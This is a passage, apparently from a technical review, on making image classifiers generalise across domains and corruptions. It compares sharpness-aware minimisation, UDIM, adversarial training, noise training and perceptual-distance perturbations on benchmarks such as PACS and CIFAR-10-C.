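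## Why perturb the data if the weights are already being perturbed?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) leaves the training images alone and perturbs the network's weights instead. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. If $L_s(\theta)$ is the average loss on the source data and $\nu$ is a change to the weights, the objective is

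$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le r} \; L_s(\theta+\nu)$$

where the radius $r$ is often 0.05. This is adversarial training with the perturbation moved from the input to the weights. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the batch's loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights uphill to $\theta + r\,g/\|g\|_2$.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new position.
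4. Go back to $\theta$ and take an ordinary training step using the second gradient.

The second gradient doubles the computation. Foret and colleagues therefore let the networks without SAM train for up to twice as many passes through the data, and SAM still did better. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, it cut the error rate of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%. Their theorem bounds the loss only on new data from the training distribution, not on data from other domains.

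### Flat minima and new domains

Suppose a model has one weight, and its source loss has two minima. The first has a loss of 0.02 and a curvature of 100, and the second has a loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 4. Standard training favors the first. Moving the weight by 0.05 raises the loss to 0.145 at the first minimum but only to 0.055 at the second, so SAM favors the second. If a new domain shifts the whole loss curve sideways by 0.1, the loss becomes 0.52 at the sharp minimum and 0.07 at the flat one.

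This is roughly why Cha, Chun and colleagues (*SWAD*, 2021) expected flatness to matter even more across domains than within one. Their method finds flat regions by averaging the weights from many consecutive training steps. With several source domains, it raised accuracy on PACS from 85.5% to 88.1%, and average accuracy over five datasets from 63.3% to 66.9%. But a new domain can also raise the minimum loss in a flat region, and flatness on the source doesn't show whether this will happen.

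Their theorem is much weaker than these results. It bounds the target loss by the worst-case loss near the trained weights, a divergence between source and target, and a sampling term. The loss is capped at 1, but the divergence term alone reaches 1 when the two domains share no images. The sampling term grows with the number of weights. For a network with 23 million weights trained on 10,000 images, it exceeds 70 if the space of possible weights is only ten times as wide as the radius.

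Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared SAM with Adam, a standard optimiser, on four small datasets. Average accuracy on the target domains was 3.4 percentage points higher with SAM (the 4.76% in their abstract is a relative gain). Most of this gain came from a version of MNIST with every pixel value raised by 1, where accuracy was 84.97% with Adam and 93.88% with SAM. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, SAM improved accuracy only from 25.26% to 26.10%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the SAM runs used a learning rate ten times as high.

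*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence against flatness as a general guide. It examined 72 CLIP models, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter models made more errors on ImageNet-R, on sketches and on a set of unusually hard photographs. The learning rate probably explains this, since higher rates produced flatter models but also did more damage to the features CLIP had learned from the web. The result shows that a flatter model can be worse on new domains, but not that flattening a model harms it.

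Flatness can also change while the model's predictions stay the same. For example, if a model multiplies its input by $uv$, its curvature at a minimum is proportional to $u^2+v^2$. That sum is 2 for $u=v=1$ and about 100 for $u=10$ and $v=0.1$, although both versions give identical predictions. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore used a measure that limits each weight's perturbation in proportion to the weight's size, and still found no reliable link between flatness and accuracy. Some later work still assumes there is one. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025), for instance, cites earlier studies for the view that flat minima tend to generalise better to unseen domains.

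### What a weight perturbation misses

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of perturbation in a single linear layer, which turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by $W\delta$, and changing the weights by $\Delta$ changes it by $\Delta x$. Training against one kind of perturbation can give some protection against the other, but input perturbations have a large effect where the weights are large, and weight perturbations where the inputs are large.

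This difference matters when a new domain contains something the source lacks. Suppose one background pixel is always 0 in the source images, and the model gives it a weight of 5. Changing that weight has no effect on the source loss, so the loss is flat in that direction and SAM does not reduce the weight. In a target domain where the pixel is 1, the model's score shifts by 5. Perturbing the pixel by 0.1 during training would have shifted the score by 0.5 and exposed the problem. Weight decay would also shrink this weight, but it pulls all weights towards zero, whether or not they are harmful.

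SAM also uses one weight perturbation for a whole batch, whereas adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image. In tests by Zhang, He and colleagues, SAM gave some protection against adversarial inputs without lowering ordinary accuracy, but much less than adversarial training did. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with attacks limited to an $\ell_2$ radius of 32/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
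|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SAM | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_2$) | 64.2 | 57.5 |

They also analyse a toy problem with one reliable feature and many weak ones that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training with radius $\varepsilon$ multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the weak features. SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\varepsilon^2$. With $\eta=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by less than 1%.

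Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, prove a link between flatness and tolerance of input changes for networks with one hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. They divide the input space into cells within which the loss barely varies, so a shift that keeps every image in its cell has almost no effect on it. If the target images fall into different cells from the source images, the bound adds a penalty for the difference, which flatness doesn't remove.

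### A bound with the divergence taken out

Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*, argue that flatness on the source is not enough. They start from an earlier bound on the loss in a target domain $e$:

$$\text{target loss} \;\le\; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le r} L_s(\theta+\nu) \;+\; D_f(P_s\,\|\,P_e) \;+\; h_0\big(\|\theta\|_2^2/r^2\big)$$

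SAM reduces the first term of the bound, and weight decay reduces the third. The middle term is an f-divergence between source and target, which does not depend on the weights. The guarantee for SAM is therefore weak, but this does not by itself show that SAM has missed better weights, because a constant term in the bound does not change which weights minimise it.

Their method, UDIM, replaces the divergence with something that does depend on the weights. Let $N_\theta$ be the set of weights within $r$ of $\theta$ whose source loss is within a small tolerance of the loss at $\theta$. The *inconsistency score* is the largest gap between the loss on any domain and the loss on the source, anywhere in this flat region:

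$$I(\theta) = \max_{e}\;\max_{\theta'\in N_\theta}\;\big|L_e(\theta')-L_s(\theta')\big|$$

For $m$ equally likely domains, including the source, the new bound is

$$\text{average loss over domains} \;\le\; \max_{\|\nu\|_2\le r} L_s(\theta+\nu) \;+\; \Big(1-\frac1m\Big) I(\theta) \;+\; h\big(\|\theta\|_2^2/r^2\big)$$

Shin and colleagues say that training can reduce every term. But computing $I(\theta)$ requires data from every domain, including the ones nobody has seen.

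The central part of the bound is also close to plain arithmetic. Suppose four domains have losses of 0.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8, and the first is the source. The average loss is 1.0. The source loss plus three quarters of the largest gap between the source and another domain is 0.1 + 0.75 × 1.7 = 1.375. For any model, this sum is at least as large as the average. The theorem extends this to nearby weights and allows for sampling error. It gives a sensible target for training, but does not provide a way to reach it with source data alone.

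### One step of UDIM

UDIM first trains with SAM for a while to reach a flat region of the source loss. Each later step then has two stages.

**Perturbing the images.** Shin and colleagues want images that would have a high loss even after a small change to the weights. To a first approximation, the highest loss within a weight radius $r'$ is the current loss plus $r'$ times the length of its gradient with respect to the weights. The algorithm takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this sum fastest:

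$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{q}{\|q\|_2}, \qquad q = \nabla_x\big\{L(\theta,x,y) + r'\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)\|_2\big\}$$

Suppose $r'=0.05$ and two altered copies of a photograph are within the allowed perturbation range. One has a loss of 2.0 and a gradient length of 2, for a total of $2.0 + 0.05 \times 2 = 2.1$. The other has a loss of 1.9 and a gradient length of 10, for a total of $1.9 + 0.05 \times 10 = 2.4$. FGSM and PGD search for the first copy, while UDIM searches for the second, where the model is less stable.

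**Updating the weights.** The update lowers the SAM loss on the original images plus two terms that involve the perturbed copies:

$$\max_{\|\nu\|_2\le r} L_s(\theta+\nu) \;+\; \lambda\Big(r'\,\|\nabla_\theta \tilde L_s(\theta)\|_2 \;+\; \big\|\mathrm{Var}(\tilde G)-\mathrm{Var}(G)\big\|_2\Big)$$

Here $\tilde L_s$ is the average loss on the perturbed copies, $G$ and $\tilde G$ are the sets of per-image gradients for the original and perturbed images, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of those gradients for each weight. The first added term makes the loss on the perturbed copies flatter, and the second makes the gradients vary by similar amounts in both sets. The objective also includes a weight-decay term.

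Ideally the second term would compare the curvature of the loss on the two sets, but that requires too many second derivatives. Shin and colleagues instead use gradient variance, which takes little computation, and compute it only for the final layer. Unlike adversarial data augmentation, the update never directly lowers the average loss on the perturbed copies.

Shin and colleagues argue that matching the variances also matches the losses. For a squared-error loss, the gradient for the final layer's bias is the prediction error, so the mean of its square is the loss. However, their definition of variance subtracts the mean gradient, which this argument leaves out. If the errors are −0.1 and 0.1 on two original images and 0.9 and 1.1 on their copies, the variance is 0.02 in both cases, but the mean squared errors are 0.01 and 1.01. The gradient-length term partly corrects for this by penalising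 the large mean error on the copies.

### Are the real domains inside the ball?

The bound takes its maximum over real domains, while the algorithm searches near each training image. Shin and colleagues connect the two by assuming that all other domains lie within a finite perturbation of the source data. If a set of sketches lies outside the region UDIM searches, the loss gap on perturbed photographs could fall to zero while the gap on sketches stays at 1.7, and the bound would not improve.

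The distances involved make the assumption doubtful, as they did for the Wasserstein guarantees. By the same rough estimate (a change of 0.4 in every value), a sketch is an $\ell_2$ distance of about 155 from a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, while the default $\varepsilon$ is 1. Shin and colleagues' implementation multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the raw gradient without scaling it to length 1, so $\varepsilon$ sets no fixed limit on how far an image can move, and images with small gradients hardly move. A large gradient could carry an image further, but there is no particular reason for it to point towards a sketch.

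Larger perturbations create the usual problem with labels. In pictures of the perturbed images, the content becomes gradually more distorted as the step grows. Shin and colleagues preserved shapes and outlines better by perturbing whole colour channels instead of single pixels. The theory therefore explains what UDIM is designed to reduce, but not any success it has on sketches or paintings.

### Results

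The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10-C results come from a ResNet-18 and cover all five severities. The other results come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. GAM is a variant of SAM that minimises the largest gradient near the current weights. M-ADA, by Qiao and colleagues, pushes made-up domains away from the source.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | PACS, one source | PACS, three sources | Office-Home, one source | Office-Home, three sources |
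|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.9 | 66.9 | 85.3 | 54.5 | 67.0 |
| M-ADA | 70.2 | 65.1 | 85.4 | – | – |
| SAM | 71.8 | 64.8 | 85.9 | 55.8 | 68.5 |
| UDIM with SAM | 74.2 | 74.7 | 88.7 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| GAM | 72.8 | 65.4 | 86.0 | 58.1 | 69.8 |
| UDIM with GAM | 75.3 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 58.1 | 69.6 |

The largest gain is on PACS with one source domain, where UDIM adds 9.9 points to SAM. But SAM does worse than standard training there, so the gain over standard training is 7.8 points. The improvement is greatest when the source domain is photographs, with accuracy on the other three domains rising from 46.7% to 67.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, the advantage over SAM grows with the severity of the corruption, from 1.3 points at the lowest level to 3.7 at the highest.

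On Office-Home, by contrast, a better way of perturbing the weights helped as much as perturbing the data. UDIM improved on SAM by 1 to 2 points, but GAM without any perturbed data did slightly better than UDIM with SAM, and adding UDIM to GAM brought no gain. On DomainNet, UDIM raised accuracy from 25.2% to 27.0% with one source domain, but with five source domains accuracy was 44.3% with or without it. The single-source figures are averages, and the effect varied by source. Accuracy fell from 26.9% to 23.8% when the source was infographics and rose from 6.9% to 12.6% when it was quick doodles.

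### How much comes from the perturbed data?

Shin and colleagues tested UDIM on PACS with a single source, replacing one part of the method at a time. They replaced SAM on the source images with standard training, their own perturbation with FGSM or PGD, and the gradient terms with ordinary or SAM training on the perturbed copies. The full method did best in every comparison, which suggests that each part contributes. None of these tests replaced the worst-case perturbation with random noise, so they don't show how much searching for the worst case adds.

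They also combined SAM with existing augmentation methods. With one source domain on PACS, these combinations reached between 61.02% and 68.59% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for SAM alone and 74.7% for UDIM. The best combination used MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of different images. Perturbing both weights and data is therefore not enough to match UDIM. These combinations lack both UDIM's perturbation and its gradient terms, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to UDIM's higher accuracy.

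Each result is normally the average of three runs. For PACS with photographs as the source, the standard deviations are 1.1 points for SAM and 0.8 for UDIM, far too small to explain a difference of 20.7 points. Gains of a point or two on other datasets are less certain, partly because of how Shin and colleagues chose the settings. They fixed $r$ at 0.05, tried values from 1 to 10 for both $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$, and reported the best performance they observed, without saying whether it was best on source validation data or on the target domains. Within each run, they chose the final model by its accuracy on source validation data.

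Tuning probably does not explain the whole gain on PACS, since Shin and colleagues found that UDIM kept its advantage over SAM as they varied the main settings. UDIM also used half as many original images per batch as the other methods, because each image comes with a perturbed copy, and a smaller batch can itself change how a network generalises.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues included UDIM in the CIFAR-10-C comparison for PAPT++. Their scores for UDIM's three versions match the originally published ones at every severity, so they appear to have copied them instead of running the method again.

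## Does it make models robust to noise, blur and other corruptions?

Published results differ on whether adversarial training helps or hurts against common corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, UDIM gained about 5 points over standard training, and Yi and colleagues gained 16 with ordinary adversarial training. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training lost 2 points. This difference is surprising because noise, blur and compression, much like small perturbations, change a picture's pixels but not the object in it, so they should be an easy test for adversarial training.

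### The argument for a link

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that worst-case perturbations and random noise expose the same errors. They start with a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the distance from an image to that boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The image crosses the boundary when this part exceeds $d$, so the error rate $\mu$ in noise fixes the distance:

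$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The full noise vector is much longer, typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, its nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

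Deep networks follow the formula for flat boundaries fairly closely, even though their own boundaries are not flat. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most images lay near the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network departed most from that line, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

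A second argument makes no assumption about the model. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. When $\sigma = 0.1$, a model that keeps the typical copy at least 0.5 away from any error can get at most about one copy in 3.5 million wrong. So a model can be robust around noisy images only if it is nearly perfect on the noisy images themselves. The theorem does not apply to robustness around clean images, where the link can fail. Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better on noisy images.

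Ford and colleagues then tested a public CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained, and a network they had trained themselves on images with added Gaussian noise. Both had higher average accuracy than a standard network on CIFAR-10-C, excluding Gaussian noise. The noise-trained network's average was slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's, but the adversarially trained network did better on every kind of blur. Both did much worse than the standard network on fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7% with standard training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

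Ford and colleagues also found that the results depend on the file format. The published ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files, so compression adds a second, fainter distortion. A network trained on Gaussian noise labelled 57% of severely noisy photographs correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% when the published files were used, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. Across the benchmark, noise training raised accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% when the corruptions were applied in memory (with three left out), but only from 38.8% to 42.7% on the published files.

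### Losses on ImageNet

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported the opposite result for ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They tested adversarially trained networks that other groups had built. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Network and training | All corruptions | Without noise | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation |
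|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 39.2 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 45.0 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.0 | 35.9 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 54.1 |

Fog and contrast, two of the fifteen corruptions, account for about half of the overall loss in both networks. Some of the rest probably reflects a general loss of accuracy. Even on unaltered photographs, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 75.2% for a standard one. An AlexNet trained against a single perturbation shared by all images gained 1.1 points on the benchmark, but its accuracy in fog fell from 18.1% to 4.3%.

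### How much depends on the radius?

Both groups had used ready-made networks, whose builders had chosen the radius to stop attackers. Kireev and colleagues trained their own and varied the radius. On CIFAR-10-C, their ResNet-18 scored 74.6% with standard training and 73.8% with the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. With a radius of 1/255 it scored 82.7%. The best $\ell_2$ radius was 0.1, a fifth of the value common in work on attacks, and gave 83.4%.

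The next table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10-C changes with the $\ell_2$ radius, in per cent. A radius of 0 is standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
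| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at large radii to the loss of ordinary accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. The best radius depends heavily on the corruption. It is about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while for fog and low contrast every positive radius lowers accuracy.

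They chose each radius by its accuracy on the same fifteen corruptions they report scores for, which could inflate the results. They then repeated the choice using four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The choice changed in only one case, and the test score there stayed the same, so the tuning probably did not inflate the results by much. But speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the test set. Someone who doesn't know whether to expect noise or fog still has no good way to choose between a perturbation radius of 0.5 and no perturbation.

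The benefit nearly disappears on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class, because searching for the best radius on the full dataset would have required too much computation. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with standard training, 47.7% with the best $\ell_\infty$ radius and 48.4% with the best $\ell_2$ radius. A small radius avoids losses like those Rusak and colleagues found, but improves accuracy by less than one percentage point.

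The radius does not explain the whole disagreement. Mądry's network improved on standard training in Ford's tests, while Kireev and colleagues found a slight loss at 8/255. Kireev's group used a smaller network and different training settings, and took the corrupted images from the published files, whereas Ford's group corrupted the images in memory. Network size does not seem to matter much at small radii. When Kireev's group switched to the larger architecture Ford's group had used, the best $\ell_2$ radius still raised accuracy from 75.6% to 85.5%.

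Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the two, so a model that is 90% confident and right 75% of the time has an error of 15%. On CIFAR-10-C, this error fell from 16.6% to 10.5% with the best $\ell_2$ radius. On ImageNet-100, $\ell_2$ training lowered it only from 10.0% to 9.4%, and $\ell_\infty$ training raised it to 12.4%. A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. For example, on a test set with equally many pictures of each class, a model that gives every class the same probability has an error of zero.

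### Why can a tiny radius help against large corruptions?

A radius of 0.1 is small compared with the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The average $\ell_2$ distance between a corrupted image and its original ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change, and most averages are between 2 and 10.

Ford's formula gives a plausible reason, at least for noise. Gaussian noise with a length of 5.54 is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so it moves the image only about 0.1 in any one direction. If the nearest boundary is 0.1 away, the noise pushes the image across it 16% of the time. If adversarial training moves the boundary out to 0.2, the error rate falls to 2.3%. Adding 0.1 to the margin in the worst direction therefore removes most of the errors caused by noise more than fifty times that length.

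A blur or a pattern of frost is not random, so it may or may not point towards a weak spot, and the formula gives no figure for it. Kireev and colleagues think a similar mechanism may apply to these corruptions, but acknowledge that their setting is more complicated than Ford's.

Reducing the slope of the loss does not fully explain why adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images. When the radius is small enough, adversarial training amounts to a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input. Kireev and colleagues trained a network with that penalty directly and tuned its strength. The network reached 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, an improvement less than half as large as the one from adversarial training.

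### Random noise and worst-case noise

Training on random noise avoids the search for worst-case perturbations, but at first it seems to work less well than adversarial training. With Gaussian noise on every training image, Kireev's network scored 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C, about 3 points lower. If the two kinds of error are so closely linked, random noise should work nearly as well.

They traced the difference to what each method minimises. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, so the noisy copies of an image lie close to a sphere around it. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\sigma = 0.05$, its radius is 2.77. Noise training lowers the average loss on this sphere but does not guarantee a low loss inside it, including at the clean original, whereas adversarial training lowers the highest loss anywhere in a ball around the original, including at the original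 itself.

Kireev and colleagues tested this by adding noise of increasring strength to 1,000 test images. The network trained on noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ had its lowest loss just under that level and did worse on images with less noise. It had adapted to the amount of noise as well as its type, which they call σ-overfitting. The adversarially trained network showed no such dip in loss.

Keeping half of the images in each batch clean stops the network from specialising in one noise level and raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is better than adversarial training, but the comparison is unfair because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and two others resemble it. The last column of the table leaves out all three and averages the other twelve. All figures are percentages.

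| Training method | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Noise on half of the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_2$) | 93.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 |

On corruptions that neither method trained on, training with a mix of clean images and images with random noise works as well as training with worst-case perturbations. Worst-case perturbations had seemed better because people had applied random noise without mixing in enough clean images. Mixing clean images into adversarial training left its accuracy about the same or slightly lower. This fits the explanation, because adversarial perturbations are tiny and already cover the area around the clean image.

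The contrast is sharper on ImageNet-100. Training with noise on every image gave 46.7% accuracy on corrupted images, slightly below standard training. Adding noise to only half of the training images gave 55.2%, nearly 7 points above the best adversarial training. Some of that lead again comes from the noise corruptions in the test, and accuracy on clean images fell by almost 3 points.

### Learning the worst kind of noise

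Rusak and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about random noise on the full ImageNet. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further with noise added to half of each batch, tuning the noise level $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. When the noise corruptions were excluded, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed.

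They then brought the worst case back in a milder form. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the worst perturbation of each image, but their method looks for the worst *distribution* of noise:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon$$

A small generator network with weights $\phi$ turns random numbers into noise $\delta$, which the algorithm scales to length $\varepsilon$. The generator does not take the image as input, and in the basic version it produces the noise for each pixel independently, so it can learn the distribution of the noise values but not a spatial pattern. Even with these restrictions, the median length needed to fool a standard ResNet-50 is 16.2 for the learned noise, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise.

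The classifier and the generator train in turns. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier stays robust to them. At regular intervals a fresh generator replaces the old one, which might start to produce only one kind of noise. The table compares the results on ImageNet-C, in per cent.

| Training method | All corruptions | Without noise | Snow |
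|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2 | 42.3 | 33 |
| Gaussian noise, tuned | 49.4 | 47.1 | 35 |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 51.1 | 47.7 | 36 |
| Learned noise, small patches | 50.4 | 47.0 | 39 |
| Small patches plus stylised images | 52.6 | 50.6 | 48 |

In the patch version, noise can be correlated within areas of 3 by 3 pixels, which produces flecks that look a little like snow and help against snow. The stylised images are ImageNet pictures repainted with the textures of artworks. On corruptions other than noise, the learned noise improves on tuned Gaussian noise by at most 0.6 points. Choosing what to vary matters more than searching for the worst variant, as it does with image edits and generated pictures.

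Training with either Gaussian or learned noise lowered accuracy in fog only from 46% to 44%, whereas accuracy fell to 5.8% with the off-the-shelf adversarially trained ResNet-50. Training on strong perturbations therefore does not in itself ruin performance in fog.

### Fog, contrast and spatial frequency

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes of light across the picture, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) linked the frequencies of common corruptions to the robustness of classifiers trained in different ways.

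The rough explanation for the fog result is that a network trained against small perturbations should rely less on fine detail, which is faint enough for them to overwrite, and more on the broad pattern of light and dark. This should help with noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, which mainly disturb detail, but hurt in fog, which lays a broad haze over the picture. Lowering the contrast also mostly changes the broad pattern, or low frequencies, because it weakens all frequencies by the same proportion and low frequencies make up most of the picture.

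Kireev's scores for individual corruptions mostly agree. With the best $\ell_2$ radius, accuracy rose by 13 points on pixelation and 11 on JPEG compression, and fell by 11 in fog and 13 at low contrast. Brightness is an exception. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, although brightening a picture adds nearly the same amount everywhere, which is the lowest possible frequency, and at full strength moves images further than any other corruption in the set.

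Another possibility is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and adversarial training has taught the network to ignore small differences. A brightened picture keeps most of these differences, so the network can still classify it. The scores are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it.

Models also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this by taking the Fourier transform of a model's gradient with respect to its input. The frequencies that mattered most depended on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method. An explanation that works for small CIFAR-10 images may therefore fail for ImageNet photographs. They also used their measure during training to steer which frequencies a network relies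 on, and this raised accuracy in robustness tests.

AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues (2020), largely avoids the loss in fog. It trains on clean and adversarial images together, with separate batch normalisation layers for each, and uses only the normalisation layers for clean images at test time. In the tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp scored 88.2% in fog, compared with 88.5% for standard training and 77.5% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. In Gaussian noise it scored 77.0%, compared with 47.1% for standard training and 83.4% for adversarial training.

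Most of the loss in fog is avoidable, although the improvement could come from the extra normalisation, the clean images or both. AdvProp scored 82.9% overall on CIFAR-10-C, almost the same as the 82.7% of plain $\ell_\infty$ training, and it can take up to 50% longer to train. Its advantage is clearer on clean images, where it scored 94.7%, compared with 93.3%.

### Limits based on visual similarity

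Pixel distance is a poor measure of how badly a corruption damages an image. CIFAR-10-C includes an elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the image. As its severity rises from the lowest level to the highest, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the original *falls* from 7.37 to 4.76. Fog and brightness changes both produce large pixel distances, but fog does far more damage.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two pictures by their activations in the layers of a neural network. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for image $x$, and $\alpha_l$ is that layer's weight, then

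$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2 = \sum_l \alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

This distance uses weights fitted to people's judgements about which images look alike. Kireev and colleagues found that it tracks a standard network's error rate more closely than the $\ell_2$ distance does for every group of corruptions except noise.

Adversarial training with an LPIPS limit is slow because no simple formula moves a picture back inside the limit after each step. Kireev and colleagues speed it up by changing the activations of several layers directly, each within its own $\ell_2$ limit, without requiring that a real picture could produce them. With this relaxation, one gradient step is enough. On CIFAR-10, training takes 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 for standard training, 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier LPIPS method.

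The relaxed version scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 points more than $\ell_2$ training. Three runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2, so the difference is small but probably real. The improvement comes almost entirely from the noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, the relaxed version averaged 84.0%, against 83.8% for $\ell_2$ training, which is disappointing for a distance meant to capture what people see. On ImageNet-100 it scored 48.8%, a gain of 0.4 points.

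Worst-case perturbations are more useful as an addition to random image edits than on their own. AugMix, which blends randomly edited copies of each image, scored 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C by itself, more than any form of adversarial training in the comparison. Adding the relaxed perturbations raised this to 88.5%. On ImageNet-100, the same addition raised AugMix's score from 52.3% to 54.8%, a larger gain than adversarial training gave a network without AugMix.

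### Recent scores

Later work has often kept the large radius. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve existing forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The $\ell_\infty$ radius was 8/255, and methods that also used $\ell_2$ perturbations had an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 scored 75.20%, and the best of the twelve scored 75.94%.

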